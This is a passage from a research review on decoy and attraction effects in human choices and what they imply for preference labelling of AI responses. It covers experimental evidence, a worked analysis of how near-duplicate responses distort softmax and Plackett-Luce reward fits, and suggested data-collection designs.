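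A picture does not always remove the effect, though. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments in which people chose between points on a scatterplot. Two found good evidence of attraction and the third was inconclusive. Each point's position represents a pair of numbers, so a scatterplot may be more like a table than a photograph. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* draws a similar distinction between visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, and those they don't, such as its colour. Labellers can see the length of a response as an amount, but not its tone, and they have to read the response to judge its accuracy.

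### What counts as a fair test?

Huber, Payne and Puto, who first reported the attraction effect in 1982, argued in their reply, *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014), that inconsistent results were unsurprising in studies where conditions weakened the effect. According to the summary of their reply in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025), the effect weakens when people already strongly prefer the target or the competitor, have difficulty seeing that the target beats the decoy, differ in how much they care about each attribute, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself.

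Some of Frederick's studies are open to this criticism. Someone who dislikes grape flavouring will not switch to it because a weaker version is available, and the jelly bean decoys tasted of dirt, grass and earwax. The gamble studies are harder to dismiss. In the study with prizes of $12 and $33, the decoy offered $30 with the same wheel as the target, so it was clearly worse, and only one participant in the wheel condition chose it. When people were asked to estimate the probabilities from the wheels, their average estimates were within two percentage points of the true values.

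Existing preferences also limit how widely the results of the successful experiments apply. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that researchers had studied the attraction effect only in people who were close to indifferent between the two main options. The effect measured in such people will be larger than the effect in a population where many already clearly prefer one option.

Researchers can also misuse a list of conditions to explain away any failure, so the best test meets the conditions in advance. Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett attempted this with films, which people know and care about and which aren't described by two simple attributes. Trendl (2019), in *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics*, reports two preregistered experiments in which participants rated films, chose between them and then judged how similar they were. To find suitable films, Trendl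 used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that measures how similar films are from the words used to describe them.

Each decoy film shared many genres with its target, while the target and competitor shared none. The decoy's rating was at least three points lower than the other two films' ratings on a seven-point scale. According to Rath and colleagues, the published 2021 version of this work met every condition in Huber's list, and participants chose the decoys in only 4.3% of trials. The attraction effect was zero. Trendl concludes that the effect does not extend to real-world choices. In a further experiment with colours, she tested whether the effect depends on how easily people can separate an option's attributes, but the results were inconclusive.

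### A decoy that is worse than everything

Rath and colleagues explain the film result differently. They argue that a decoy has to be clearly worse than the target but roughly as good as the competitor when people compare whole options. A film that someone rates three points below both alternatives is worse than both, so it doesn't help one more than the other.

This requirement is stricter than the usual definition, which compares options one attribute at a time. In the running example, the decoy (8, 3) meets the usual definition because A (9, 4) is better on both accuracy and brevity, while B (6, 8) is better only on brevity. But with weights of 4 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, A and B each total 48 and the decoy totals 41. If a labeller works with these totals, the decoy is worse than both by the same margin, so it fails the stricter test.

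Whether labellers combine a response's qualities into one judgement probably depends on the task. Rath and colleagues cite research by Hayes and colleagues (2024), who found that context effects shrink when people can put the attributes on a common scale, because they then judge each option as a whole. Accuracy and brevity have no common unit, which should make labellers more susceptible to a decoy. But asking labellers about overall quality encourages them to combine the two.

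The stricter requirement also conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model. If A and B are equally good, the model gives them the same chance of beating any third response. A decoy that usually loses to A but draws with B violates this even when people compare only two responses at a time.

Rath and colleagues tested their idea with shapes in four experiments on university students. In the first, they analyzed data from 61 students, who compared each decoy with either its target or its competitor. For rectangles, students chose the one with the larger area. For star-like shapes, they imagined each shape drawn in sand and chose the one that needed less extra sand to become a perfect square. The target and competitor were equally good. Students correctly rejected the decoy more often when comparing it with the target than with the competitor, by 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 points for rectangles.

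In the second experiment, 42 students saw three stars at the corners of a triangle. Of the choices that went to the target or the competitor, 53.7% went to the target, a small but clear attraction effect (50% would mean no effect). The third experiment used the same layout with rectangles and 68 students, and the target's share was exactly 50%.

These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of how lopsided the dominance was. The stars and rectangles also called for different judgements, and the stars were harder to judge. The researchers did not preregister the second or third experiment. They also did not test films or any other realistic options, so their explanation of Trendl's result remains a conjecture.

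If they are right, an ordinary bad response is a poor decoy, because a response that invents facts or ignores the question will look worse than everything else on the screen, as the unpopular films did. The decoys most likely to make people favour another response are slightly worse versions of that response with the same strengths.

### When the decoy hurts its neighbour

Rath's third experiment was also an attempt to repeat a surprising result from 2018. Spektor and colleagues had arranged three rectangles in a triangle and found that the decoy made people less likely to choose the target. Other researchers had found the usual attraction effect when the rectangles were in a row. Spektor's group reported a second reversal in 2022, using bars.

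*Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* reviews when such reversals occur. Most of the evidence comes from judgements of size, but experiments since 2021 have also found repulsion in choices that depend on taste. Repulsion seems more likely when the attributes aren't shown as numbers. It may also be more likely when people look over one whole option before moving to the next, instead of comparing the options one attribute at a time. Most people read text this first way, which is a reason not to assume that any decoy effect in labelling would favour the target.

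The reversals may be fragile. Rath and colleagues found no effect with rectangles, and they also reanalysed the 2022 data on bars. Spektor's group had varied several features of the task at once and averaged over them. When Rath and colleagues modelled those features separately, the decoy had no significant effect in either direction. They still describe repulsion as robustly documented in other work.

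Their fourth experiment examined why the layout might matter. Forty-two students compared pairs of rectangles, either level with each other or at an angle, and rated the difficulty of each choice from 1 to 7. They found the decoy easier to compare with the target than with the competitor, by 0.71 points when the rectangles were level and 0.41 points when they were at an angle. The target's advantage over the decoy may therefore be easier to notice when the options are in a row than when they form a triangle.

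The support for this explanation is indirect. The students were about equally accurate in both kinds of comparison (87% with the target and 85% with the competitor), so the layout changed how hard the task felt but did not clearly change what they chose. The researchers also did not run their own experiment with three rectangles in a row, and relied on earlier studies for that half of the contrast.

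Frederick and colleagues also suggest that repulsion can occur because a bad option taints a good one that resembles it. They mention a thought experiment in which mediocre French food puts a diner off excellent French food. Similarly, if two responses give the same argument and one contains an obvious error, a labeller may start to doubt the other. This doubt might be justified, since responses from the same model can share mistakes.

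### Time pressure and familiarity

Time pressure usually weakens the attraction effect but doesn't always remove it. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* found clear decoy effects in rapid choices, even though the gambles were shown as coloured, slanted bars. Participants had first learned which features of the bars stood for the prize and which for the probability, so they may have treated the bars much like numbers.

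Giving labellers more time could strengthen or weaken the decoy effect. A labeller who spends 10 to 15 minutes on a pair of research reports, as one project recommended, has time to notice that one response is better than another in every respect. They also have time to form a firm view of each response, which should make the decoy less useful as a guide.

Devine, Goulding and colleagues provide evidence on familiarity in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025). They analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 customers of a British grocery chain, taking prices from loyalty-card records and using ratings from the wine app Vivino as a measure of quality.

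The records did not show which wines were on the shelf, so the researchers assumed that a shopper could have bought any wine that other customers bought in the same store on the same day. They then picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was cheaper and the other had better ratings. For each set of available wines that contained one of these pairs, they averaged the price and rating of all the other wines and checked whether either wine in the pair was both cheaper and better rated than this average.

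When neither wine beat the average on both price and rating, shoppers split almost evenly between the two. When the cheaper wine did, the odds shifted towards it by the equivalent of about two percentage points. When the better-rated wine did, the odds shifted towards it by about one point. The authors describe the overall effect as a change of roughly 1%. The shift was larger in sets where the wine beat a greater proportion of its rivals, as expected if the rivals were acting as decoys.

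Frequent wine buyers showed a much weaker effect, and possibly none. Devine and colleagues suggest that these buyers rely on habit or on their own experience of the wines. They add that the app's ratings may be a poor measure of quality for these buyers, in which case they would have misjudged which wines these buyers saw as inferior.

The dataset is so large that chance is unlikely to explain the shift, but other factors could. No one assigned wines to stores at random, and local tastes influence both which wines enter an estimated set and which wine a shopper buys. The researchers controlled for the average price and rating in each set, the best values in it, its size and the day of the week. Their method also misses any wine that no one bought that day. Those wines include the purest decoys, so the measured effect could be smaller than the true one.

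However, Rafai and colleagues (2022), cited by Devine and colleagues, found no evidence of an attraction effect among recommended flights in a large randomised experiment with real customers of a flight-comparison website. The field evidence therefore consists of a very small shift in one setting and no detected shift in another, both far below the rises of 14 to 24 points in Frederick's numerical studies.

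### The conditions together

The table covers only the attraction effect. None of these experiments involved people labelling responses for a reward model, so the last column is an inference from published labelling formats.

| Condition | Influence on the attraction effect | Does labelling of long text usually meet it? (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| People see every attribute as a number | Strengthens it | Rarely, though some projects have labellers score each quality before choosing |
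| People judge an attribute from a picture, a taste or a description | Weakens it, and sometimes reverses it | Yes |
| People are close to indifferent between target and competitor | Strengthens it | Often, since responses from similar models can be close in quality |
| The decoy is clearly worse than the target but about as good as the competitor | Strengthens it | Sometimes, but a response with a serious fault will look worse than both |
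| People can easily see that the target beats the decoy | Strengthens it | Seldom, unless the two responses share most of their content |
| People strongly dislike the decoy | Weakens it | Sometimes, for example when a response is offensive or makes no sense |
| The options stand in a row | Strengthens it, at least for simple shapes | Partly, because responses may appear in columns but are too long to compare at a glance |
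| People take in one whole option before the next | Weakens it, and may reverse it | Yes, at least on a first reading |
| The target beats several other options | Strengthens it | Only when labellers see larger choice sets |
| People have to choose quickly | Usually weakens it | Varies with the guidelines and how the project pays |
| People know the options well | Weakens it | Partly, because a labeller may know the subject but has not seen the responses before |
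| People expect to justify their choice | Strengthens it | Sometimes, when labellers write a rationale or a supervisor checks their work |

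## Do people who judge text show these effects?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that tests this directly by asking some people to choose between two AI responses and others to choose from the same two plus a worse third. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) adds options to text-classification questions, but it tests a model rather than people. The nearest evidence about people comes from crowdworkers ranking documents, participants in search-engine studies and people rating the credibility of medical information.

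The lack of reports from labelling projects is little evidence that these effects are absent. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points out that biases in crowdsourced data go unnoticed unless someone specifically looks or controls for them.

### Ranking documents for relevance

The experiment that most resembles a labelling task is in Eickhoff's *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2018). Crowdworkers ranked three documents by their relevance to a search topic. Document A was relevant and document B was not. Eickhoff kept these two the same and changed the third. In one version it was C, which shared much of B's wording but scored lower than B on a standard formula for matching documents to a topic. In the other it was D, an irrelevant document that resembled neither A nor B. He built 50 such sets from each of three collections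 (web pages, biomedical articles and news stories).

Workers ranked B first 35% of the time when C was present and 12% of the time when D was. The gap of 23 percentage points is more than twice the average effect in the original attraction experiment with students, although that experiment compared sets of three options with pairs.

D taking first places from B could explain some of the gap, but not all of it. In both versions, A came first more often than either of the other documents. With D present, B had 12% of the first places and A had at least half of the remaining 88%, so the odds of B over A were at most 12 to 44. With C present, B had 35% and A had at most 65%, so the odds were at least 35 to 65, almost twice as high. IIA requires the odds to be the same in both versions. The change is also in the opposite direction from the similarity effect, which would have C taking first places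 mainly from B.

Eickhoff did not have workers compare A and B alone, so the experiment doesn't test regularity, and we can't tell how far C raised B's share and how far D lowered it. Using three documents in both versions does have the advantage of keeping the list the same length. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question answering systems*, found that people picking the best answer from a list favour the answers near the top, and do so more when the list is longer. An experimenter who adds a decoy to a pair could mistake this stronger preference for answers near the top for an attraction effect. Eickhoff also put the documents in random order.

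The size of the effect is harder to trust, because Eickhoff gives neither the number of judgements behind the two percentages nor a margin of error. The result is also surprising, since decoys usually matter most in close choices, and here one document was relevant and the other wasn't. The workers who ranked B first were therefore making a mistake.

They may have made it for a reason that has little to do with C being worse. A worker who doesn't understand a medical topic might see that two of the three documents are similar and conclude that their shared subject is what the search was about. If so, a document that resembled B and was just as good could have helped B just as much. This would still violate IIA, and a reward model fitted to such rankings would learn the wrong gap between A and B. But the workers would be using resemblance as a clue, and the explanations based on a dominated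 option wouldn't apply.

Eickhoff also studied systems trained on the labels. He collected labels for 4,500 topic-document pairs and compared them with expert judgements. Labels from the three-document task with decoys matched the expert judgements 71% of the time, compared with 79% for a task in which workers judged a single document as relevant or not. The drop in agreement was statistically significant in five of the nine sets of topics, and one set showed no drop.

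Two kinds of ranking algorithm also did worse when trained on the decoy labels than when trained on the single-document labels. Their scores were 0.02 to 0.06 lower on a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, and four of the six differences were significant. For web pages, one of the algorithms trained on the decoy labels scored slightly below a simple keyword formula that needs no training.

This can't all be attributed to the decoys, because the two tasks also differed in format. In the ranking task, one document always counted as relevant and the others as irrelevant, while workers in the single-document task could give either answer to any document. Rankings of A, B and D would have been a fairer comparison, but Eickhoff does not report their accuracy or train anything on them.

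### Clicks on search results

In *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, Chen, Sakai and colleagues (2023) looked for naturally occurring decoys in records from two laboratory studies of people using Chinese-language search engines. They counted one result as a decoy for another if the two were among the most similar 1% of document pairs without being nearly identical, they appeared within five places of each other on the results page, and outside assessors had graded the decoy at least two levels less relevant. One dataset had 982 such pairs across 933 queries.

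The researchers compared targets, which are results with at least one decoy, with similar documents that had none, controlling for position, search task and user. The odds of a click were about 1.44 times as high for targets in one dataset and 1.24 times as high in the other. For a result that users would otherwise click half the time, this would raise the click rate to 59% and 55%, respectively. The paper describes the effects as increases of 36.3% and 21.7% in the likelihood of a click, but those numbers are logistic regression coefficients, which measure changes in the log odds.

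Users also rated targets as slightly more useful, by 0.136 and 0.156 points on a scale that effectively ran from 0 to 4. The researchers gave every unclicked document a score of 0, so more clicks would raise the average even if users rated the documents they opened no higher. Users did not spend significantly longer reading the targets.

A simpler explanation for the clicks is that the targets were better documents. A target had to be at least two grades more relevant than its decoy, so no document from the bottom two grades could be a target. But a comparison document could be up to two grades less relevant than the target it resembled, and the regressions did not adjust for relevance.

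Clicks also differ from the choices that reward models learn from. A user can open several results, so a click on the target doesn't necessarily take one away from a competitor. A user might also open the decoy, find it disappointing and then try the similar result next to it.

In a longer paper with the same main title, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) added a third dataset, bringing the total to 841 search sessions and 2,685 queries. Documents with decoys again tended to get more clicks and higher usefulness ratings. In a separate analysis of 166 sessions, users who knew less about the topic gave higher usefulness ratings to documents with decoys. This fits the finding that regular wine buyers showed little or no decoy effect.

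The same analysis found that users clicked on these documents more, and spent longer on them, when the search task was easier. We might have expected the reverse if people rely on decoys because they find a choice difficult. But a difficult search doesn't always involve a difficult choice, since one result can still be obviously better than another. People doing an easy search may also have had more attention left for comparing the results.

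### Judging whether a page is credible

The search records show only a correlation between decoys and clicks. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) ran an experiment to test whether misinformation seems more credible beside more obvious misinformation. Different groups rated the credibility of information about COVID-19 treatments, with or without a decoy. The analysis covers 540 people, 45 in each condition.

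Overall, the decoy had no detectable effect on people's ratings. The results for smaller groups were mixed, and one of the significant changes was a fall in credibility, which the paper's discussion omits. With 45 people per condition, a comparison of two conditions can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, and the scattered results for smaller groups might be due to chance.

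Even a clear effect on ratings wouldn't show that a decoy changes choices. Someone who rates a false page at 4 out of 10 instead of 3 may still rank it below an accurate page rated 8.

Liu and He gave the same task to language models, and the decoy changed the models' ratings more often than people's. Ratings rose significantly in 15 of 27 tests and fell significantly in 5. These counts may be inaccurate, because two rows of results for Claude repeat the average ratings listed for Llama, which looks like a copying error. Still, the difference between people and models is a reason not to use models to estimate the effect on human labellers.

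### Preferences made on the spot

A decoy has less influence on labellers who have a settled view of what makes a good response, but two papers from 2026 suggest that many labellers have no such view.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to choose the better of two AI responses in 20 pairs each. The pairs came from a dataset that Anthropic released for training reward models. After some of the choices, a page presented a response as the one the participant had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times for each participant, it was actually the response they had rejected.

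Participants reported the swap in 9% of the 200 cases. One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer's name comes from an association with Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". In the original experiment of this kind, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to detect 87% of the swaps.

Participants didn't report the remaining 91% of swaps, but they may have noticed some of them. Some explanations described the response the participant had really chosen. About 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have carried on because they assumed the website had made a mistake.

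People could also miss a swap because they remembered the responses poorly, even if their preference was clear when they chose. Wu did not ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment can't separate a weak memory from a weak preference. A better sign of weak preferences is that participants agreed with the dataset's original labels in only 56.1% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The dataset's own researchers agreed with its labellers 63% of the time.

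Participants in Wu's experiment always saw two responses, so it doesn't test the effect of adding an option. The swap came after they had chosen, when the developer of an ordinary labelling project would already have recorded their choice. The experiment shows that people will defend a preference they never expressed, but a decoy would have to affect the choice itself to distort the labels.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labellers often construct a preference from whatever cues are available, or answer without having one. In one dataset, a labeller rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, labellers rated the harmfulness of three pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request in two wordings. A labeller's ratings of the two versions differed by more than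 30 points about 17% of the time. One labeller gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

When the researchers removed the less consistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent labellers also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the labels more permissive, rather than only adding random noise.

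However, this analysis measures consistency by how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. A labeller who gives every prompt about weapons a score of 95 will therefore count as more consistent than one who gives low scores to mild requests and high scores to dangerous ones, if their ratings on other themes vary equally widely. This is true even if the second labeller has thought harder. Labellers whose scores are all near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which could explain part of the 13-point difference.

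The paper's appendix gives another reason for caution. The researchers repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and took the majority view. Compared with using all the labellers, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Some verdicts were probably so close that removing either half could change them.

This analysis doesn't test an added option either. It uses numerical ratings of prompts, and no one chose between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues mention irrelevant alternatives as a known influence on choices, but they didn't vary them.

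A labeller's inconsistency also doesn't reliably show whether a decoy would affect them. Someone who chooses at random will often contradict themselves, but a decoy can't push them towards its target, so having more labellers like this would make a decoy effect harder to find. A labeller who always picks the response that wins the most comparisons against the others may give the same answer every time they see the same set, yet change it whenever a decoy is added. Repeating identical sets would never reveal this.

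Another of Eickhoff's experiments comes closer to what a decoy does, because it changed what people saw before they judged. He added three fields to each document, showing its age, its length and a made-up "k-Index", which was a random number. When the fields were filled in, workers judged 59% of documents relevant, about the same as without them. When the fields were marked "unknown", that share fell to 44%, and it fell for both relevant and irrelevant documents. Irrelevant information on the screen can therefore change judgements of text, although a field marked "unknown" is very different from a third response.

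### Would a decoy affect judgements of AI responses?

Suppose someone asks how to fix a dripping tap. Response A explains the job in full, and B is a short checklist. A labeller who can't decide between thoroughness and convenience then sees C, which gives A's explanation but leaves out turning off the water. The labeller notices that A includes this step and chooses A.

Several features of labelling make this plausible. The trade-off is hard to judge, and the labeller may not know much about plumbing. Wu's participants barely agreed with the original labels, which suggests that many comparisons are close. Responses sampled from the same model often take a similar approach, so a flawed version of a good response can appear by chance, as similar but worse documents did in the search results. C's mistake is some evidence that A is careful, but B may mention the water too, and a labeller thinking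 only about A and C could fail to give B credit for it.

The example depends on the labeller noticing the missing step, which is easy with two short answers but much harder with two long ones that share an outline and use different words. Wu's results count against a strong decoy effect here, although they are often taken as evidence that labels are easy to sway. The responses in that experiment were at most 500 characters, yet most participants didn't object when the website showed them the wrong one. If they didn't notice the error, people like them could easily miss that one response is a slightly worse version of another.

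Labellers may not compare responses quality by quality. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two AI responses before choosing between them. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, the reader focused on a strange remark in the response they chose, that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". A single example can't show how labellers usually read, but a memorable phrase could easily affect their choice more than whether one response dominates the other.

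Many comparisons aren't close. If one response answers the question and the other doesn't, few labellers need a third to help them decide. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when responses clearly differ in quality, but they expect them to be less stable on questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive. Decoys may therefore matter more when labellers judge values than when they check code or arithmetic, but none of the experiments compares the two.

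This limits the average effect. Suppose, for example, that a decoy raises its target's share by 10 points when two responses are close in quality, that a third of choice sets contain such a pair, and that one in five of those sets also contains a suitable decoy. The average rise across all sets is then about 0.7 points, even though the target's share is still 10 points too high in the affected sets. A project could therefore have very little distortion overall but a good deal in the comparisons where labellers are least certain.

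Eickhoff's result is the best reason to expect that the other options in a set can affect how people judge text, but 23 points is probably too high an estimate for the attraction effect in AI labelling. That figure came from a single experiment in which resemblance alone could have misled the workers. Consumer experiments that described quality only in words found little sign of the effect, and Liu and He found none overall when people judged medical information. The effect is most likely to appear among short responses that share most of their wording, where a labeller can see at once that one contains a mistake and another doesn't.

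## What goes wrong when near-identical responses share a choice set?

It is uncertain whether a worse third response would sway people who label text. But near-duplicates, responses so alike that people are almost indifferent between them, can distort a reward model without swaying anyone. Even if every labeller has a stable, sensible preference and records it correctly, the rewards can end up in the wrong order because the softmax choice model treats each response in the set as a separate option.

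Xu and colleagues give the fullest account of this problem. In their simplest example, the responses "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs, "dog" should still get half of the choices after "feline" is added, but a softmax model with equal rewards for all three words gives it only a third.

Near-identical responses in a choice set are the purest case of the similarity effect. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), a theory paper on the softmax model, notes that it became famous as the "red bus / blue bus" problem.

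### From the right choices to the wrong reward

The harm comes when a developer fits rewards to such choices. In a thought experiment by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people want one kind of response, 40% want another, and nobody minds which response of their preferred kind they get. Every labeller sees the same three responses, two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's.

The majority splits its choices between the two near-identical responses, so the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40%. A softmax model can match these shares exactly, but only by giving the minority's response a reward ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than the other two. If labellers had seen one response of each kind, the majority's response would have been chosen 60% of the time, and its reward would have been higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

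The same calculation works for other choice sets. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the majority's kind, and the set contains $k$ responses of that kind and $m$ of the minority's. The fitted gap is then

$$r_{\text{majority}} - r_{\text{minority}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{k}{m}$$

The first term is the reward gap a developer would get from pairs with one response of each kind. The second is the error, which depends only on the number of responses of each kind in the set. A single response facing three near-duplicates gains ln 3, or about 1.1, in reward relative to them, however many people like it. This puts the rewards in the wrong order if a majority of less than 75% prefers the duplicated kind. If 95% prefer it, the order is right, but the fitted odds shrink from 19:1 to about 6:1.

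Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the estimated gap converges to the wrong value. More careful labellers wouldn't help either, since these labellers make no mistakes. Their choices also satisfy regularity, unlike choices that show the attraction effect.

### When does the order reverse?

In practice, a language model samples the responses, so the mix of kinds varies from one set to another. Xu and colleagues prove when this leads to a reversal, assuming that the model samples each response independently. Let $\zeta$ be the base rate, the probability that a sampled response is of the majority's kind, and let $n$ be the number of responses in each set. With enough data, the reward model scores the minority's kind higher if the majority's share $p$ is below

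$$F = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}$$

$F$ is the average fraction of responses that are of the kind most labellers prefer, in sets that contain both kinds. We exclude sets with only one kind because we can't learn from them which kind people prefer. Someone choosing at random from the mixed sets would pick the majority's preferred kind a fraction $F$ of the time. If labellers pick it less often than random choice would, the softmax fit gives it the lower reward, even though most of them prefer it.

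At a base rate of 0.8, $F$ is 0.50 for sets of two, 0.60 for sets of three and 0.66 for sets of four. A 60% majority therefore loses in sets of four. In sets of three, its share equals $F$, so the strict condition for failure isn't met and the two fitted rewards approach a tie. No majority can lose in sets of two, because $F$ is 0.50 there at any base rate.

As sets get larger, $F$ approaches the base rate, so a reversal requires a model that produces the majority's preferred kind at a higher rate than the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer one kind, a model that produces it 60% of the time would never cause a reversal with independent samples, although the fitted gap would still be too small. With four options and the same majority, the reversal starts at a base rate of about 68%.

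This could be a problem for developers who keep collecting labels as they train. Early labels might correctly favour the kind of response the majority prefers, which would make that kind more common in the model's output. Once it made up more than 68% of the output, labels from new sets of four would start to favour the kind the minority prefers.

Xu and colleagues also simulated the whole process with a 60% majority and a base rate of 0.8. When labellers saw pairs, the tuned language model learned to produce the kind of response the majority preferred almost all the time, but when they saw larger sets, it almost always produced the kind the minority preferred. The same happened with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

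The swing is so extreme partly because the researchers multiply the reward by the number of labels, so the penalty for drifting from the original model matters less as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, the size of the swing depends on the penalty weight $\beta$. If the reward gap is ln(4/3) in the minority's favour and $\beta$ is 1, the majority's kind of response falls only from 80% to 75% of the tuned model's output. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it falls to 18%.

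### One prompt and simulated labellers

The same paper tests the problem on a real reward model, built on XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and reported that other prompts gave similar results. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 tended to add a little about who Oppenheimer was.

The researchers made two training sets of 800 queries each. In the first, each query had one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the second, each had one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They trained the reward model on each set with three random seeds and tested it on 1,000 pairs of new responses.

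GPT-4 did all the labelling. For each query, the researchers asked it to choose either as someone who wanted a concise answer, with probability 0.3, or as someone trying to learn more about the question, with probability 0.7. It usually chose GPT-3.5's response in the first role and a GPT-4 response in the second. Overall, it chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether the set contained one or three.

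When trained on pairs, the reward model agreed with the simulated labellers on about 70% of the test pairs. This was close to the best possible accuracy, because the model could not tell from a test pair which instruction GPT-4 had received. When trained on sets of four, the model was less than 50% accurate, which is worse than guessing, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher.

The formula predicts this result. Three GPT-4 responses sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 response, so the fitted gap is ln(9/7), or about 0.25, in favour of GPT-3.5. The reward model should have ranked the two kinds correctly if the simulated labellers had chosen GPT-4's responses more than 75% of the time, which is not far above the actual 70%.

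The experiment therefore demonstrates a modelling failure and is no evidence of a human bias, because the researchers chose the simulated labellers' tastes and kept them the same when the set grew. It shows that the problem affects a trained neural network as well as a two-parameter model on paper. It did not test whether human labellers would divide their choices in the same way.

The paper's explanation of the result contains a slip. In its example, a labeller chooses a concise response over an informative one with probability 2/5, and the paper claims that under IIA, adding two more informative responses would raise this to 2/3. IIA would actually lower it to 2/11, or about 18%, because the odds of choosing the concise response over each informative one stay at 2 to 3, which gives 2/(2+3+3+3).

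The figure of 2/3 is the result of the reverse calculation. If the labeller still chooses the concise response 2/5 of the time from the set of four, the informative responses get 1/5 each. A softmax model fitted to those shares would predict that the concise response beats any one informative response 2/3 of the time. The experiment demonstrates this prediction error, so the paper's slip doesn't affect its conclusion.

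### Does splitting the choices into pairs help?

Xu and colleagues leave the design of a better algorithm to future work, but suggest that developers could convert each choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices. They say this "could offer more robust results" but might have other flaws. Whether the conversion works depends on what the labeller recorded.

Suppose the labeller picks only the best of four responses, and the developer records that response as beating each of the other three. In the Oppenheimer example, the GPT-3.5 response wins 30% of the time, and each win produces three records of it beating a GPT-4 response. A GPT-4 response wins 70% of the time, but each win produces only one record of beating the GPT-3.5 response, because the other two losers are also from GPT-4. Each query therefore produces an average of 0.9 records in favour of GPT-3.5 and 0.7 in favour of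 GPT-4. The fitted gap is ln(9/7), the same error as before.

Recording the winner against one randomly chosen loser, as some best-of-N datasets do, doesn't help either. The GPT-3.5 response then wins an average of 0.3 recorded comparisons per query against GPT-4 responses and loses 0.7 × 1/3, or about 0.23, so the odds still favor it 9 to 7.

Asking labellers for a full ranking solves the problem. A labeller who wants an informative answer ranks all three GPT-4 responses above the GPT-3.5 response, which produces three records favouring GPT-4, while one who wants a concise answer ranks the GPT-3.5 response first, which produces three records favouring GPT-3.5. The average labeller produces 2.1 records favouring GPT-4 and 0.9 favouring GPT-3.5, so the odds are 7 to 3, the same as when labellers see one response of each kind. How labellers order the three GPT-4 responses doesn't affect these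 odds.

Fitting a Plackett-Luce model to the same full rankings creates an error in the opposite direction. The table shows the share of people each method predicts would choose the majority's preferred kind when offered one response of each kind. These predictions rest on the assumption that people rank all the responses of their preferred kind first and order responses of the same kind at random.

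| Data and model | Two responses against one, 60% majority | Three responses against one, 70% majority |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 60% | 70% |
| Top choice, softmax | 43% | 44% |
| Top choice split into pairs, Bradley-Terry | 43% | 44% |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | 67% | 80% |
| Full ranking split into pairs, Bradley-Terry | 60% | 70% |

A labeller who wants an informative answer passes over the GPT-3.5 response three times in a row. Plackett-Luce treats each choice as independent evidence against that response, even though all three come from the same preference.

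Near-duplicates are a simple case in which people's choices don't follow the Plackett-Luce model, and this matters for a wider debate about how to use rankings. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarises research by Lee, Yi and Oh, who showed that a developer can learn more from each ranking as rankings get longer, provided the model is correct. They also found that splitting the same rankings into pairs was faster to compute and worked better in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* concludes that Plackett-Luce still has some theoretical advantages.

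InstructGPT's developers split full rankings into pairs, which would have avoided the near-duplicate error. Asking labellers for only the best and the worst response, and recording that single pair, would take less work. In the Oppenheimer example, this gives 0.7 records in favour of GPT-4 and 0.3 against, which is also correct. Neither method would remove a decoy's effect on how labellers rank the responses.

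### Do people treat near-duplicates as one option?

Xu and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. There appears to be no published replication with human labellers. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* restates the finding, but describes it as a failure of reward models trained under the Bradley-Terry assumption. That description is too broad, because Xu and colleagues found that a reward model gave the right order when fitted to pairs and failed only when fitted to larger sets.

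The closest experiment with people comes from robotics. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, asked people recruited online to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. In the control condition, the two good paths were mirror images, one to the left of the obstacle and the other to the right. A third path went through the obstacle, to catch people who hadn't read the instructions. Of 40 people, 47.5% chose the left path.

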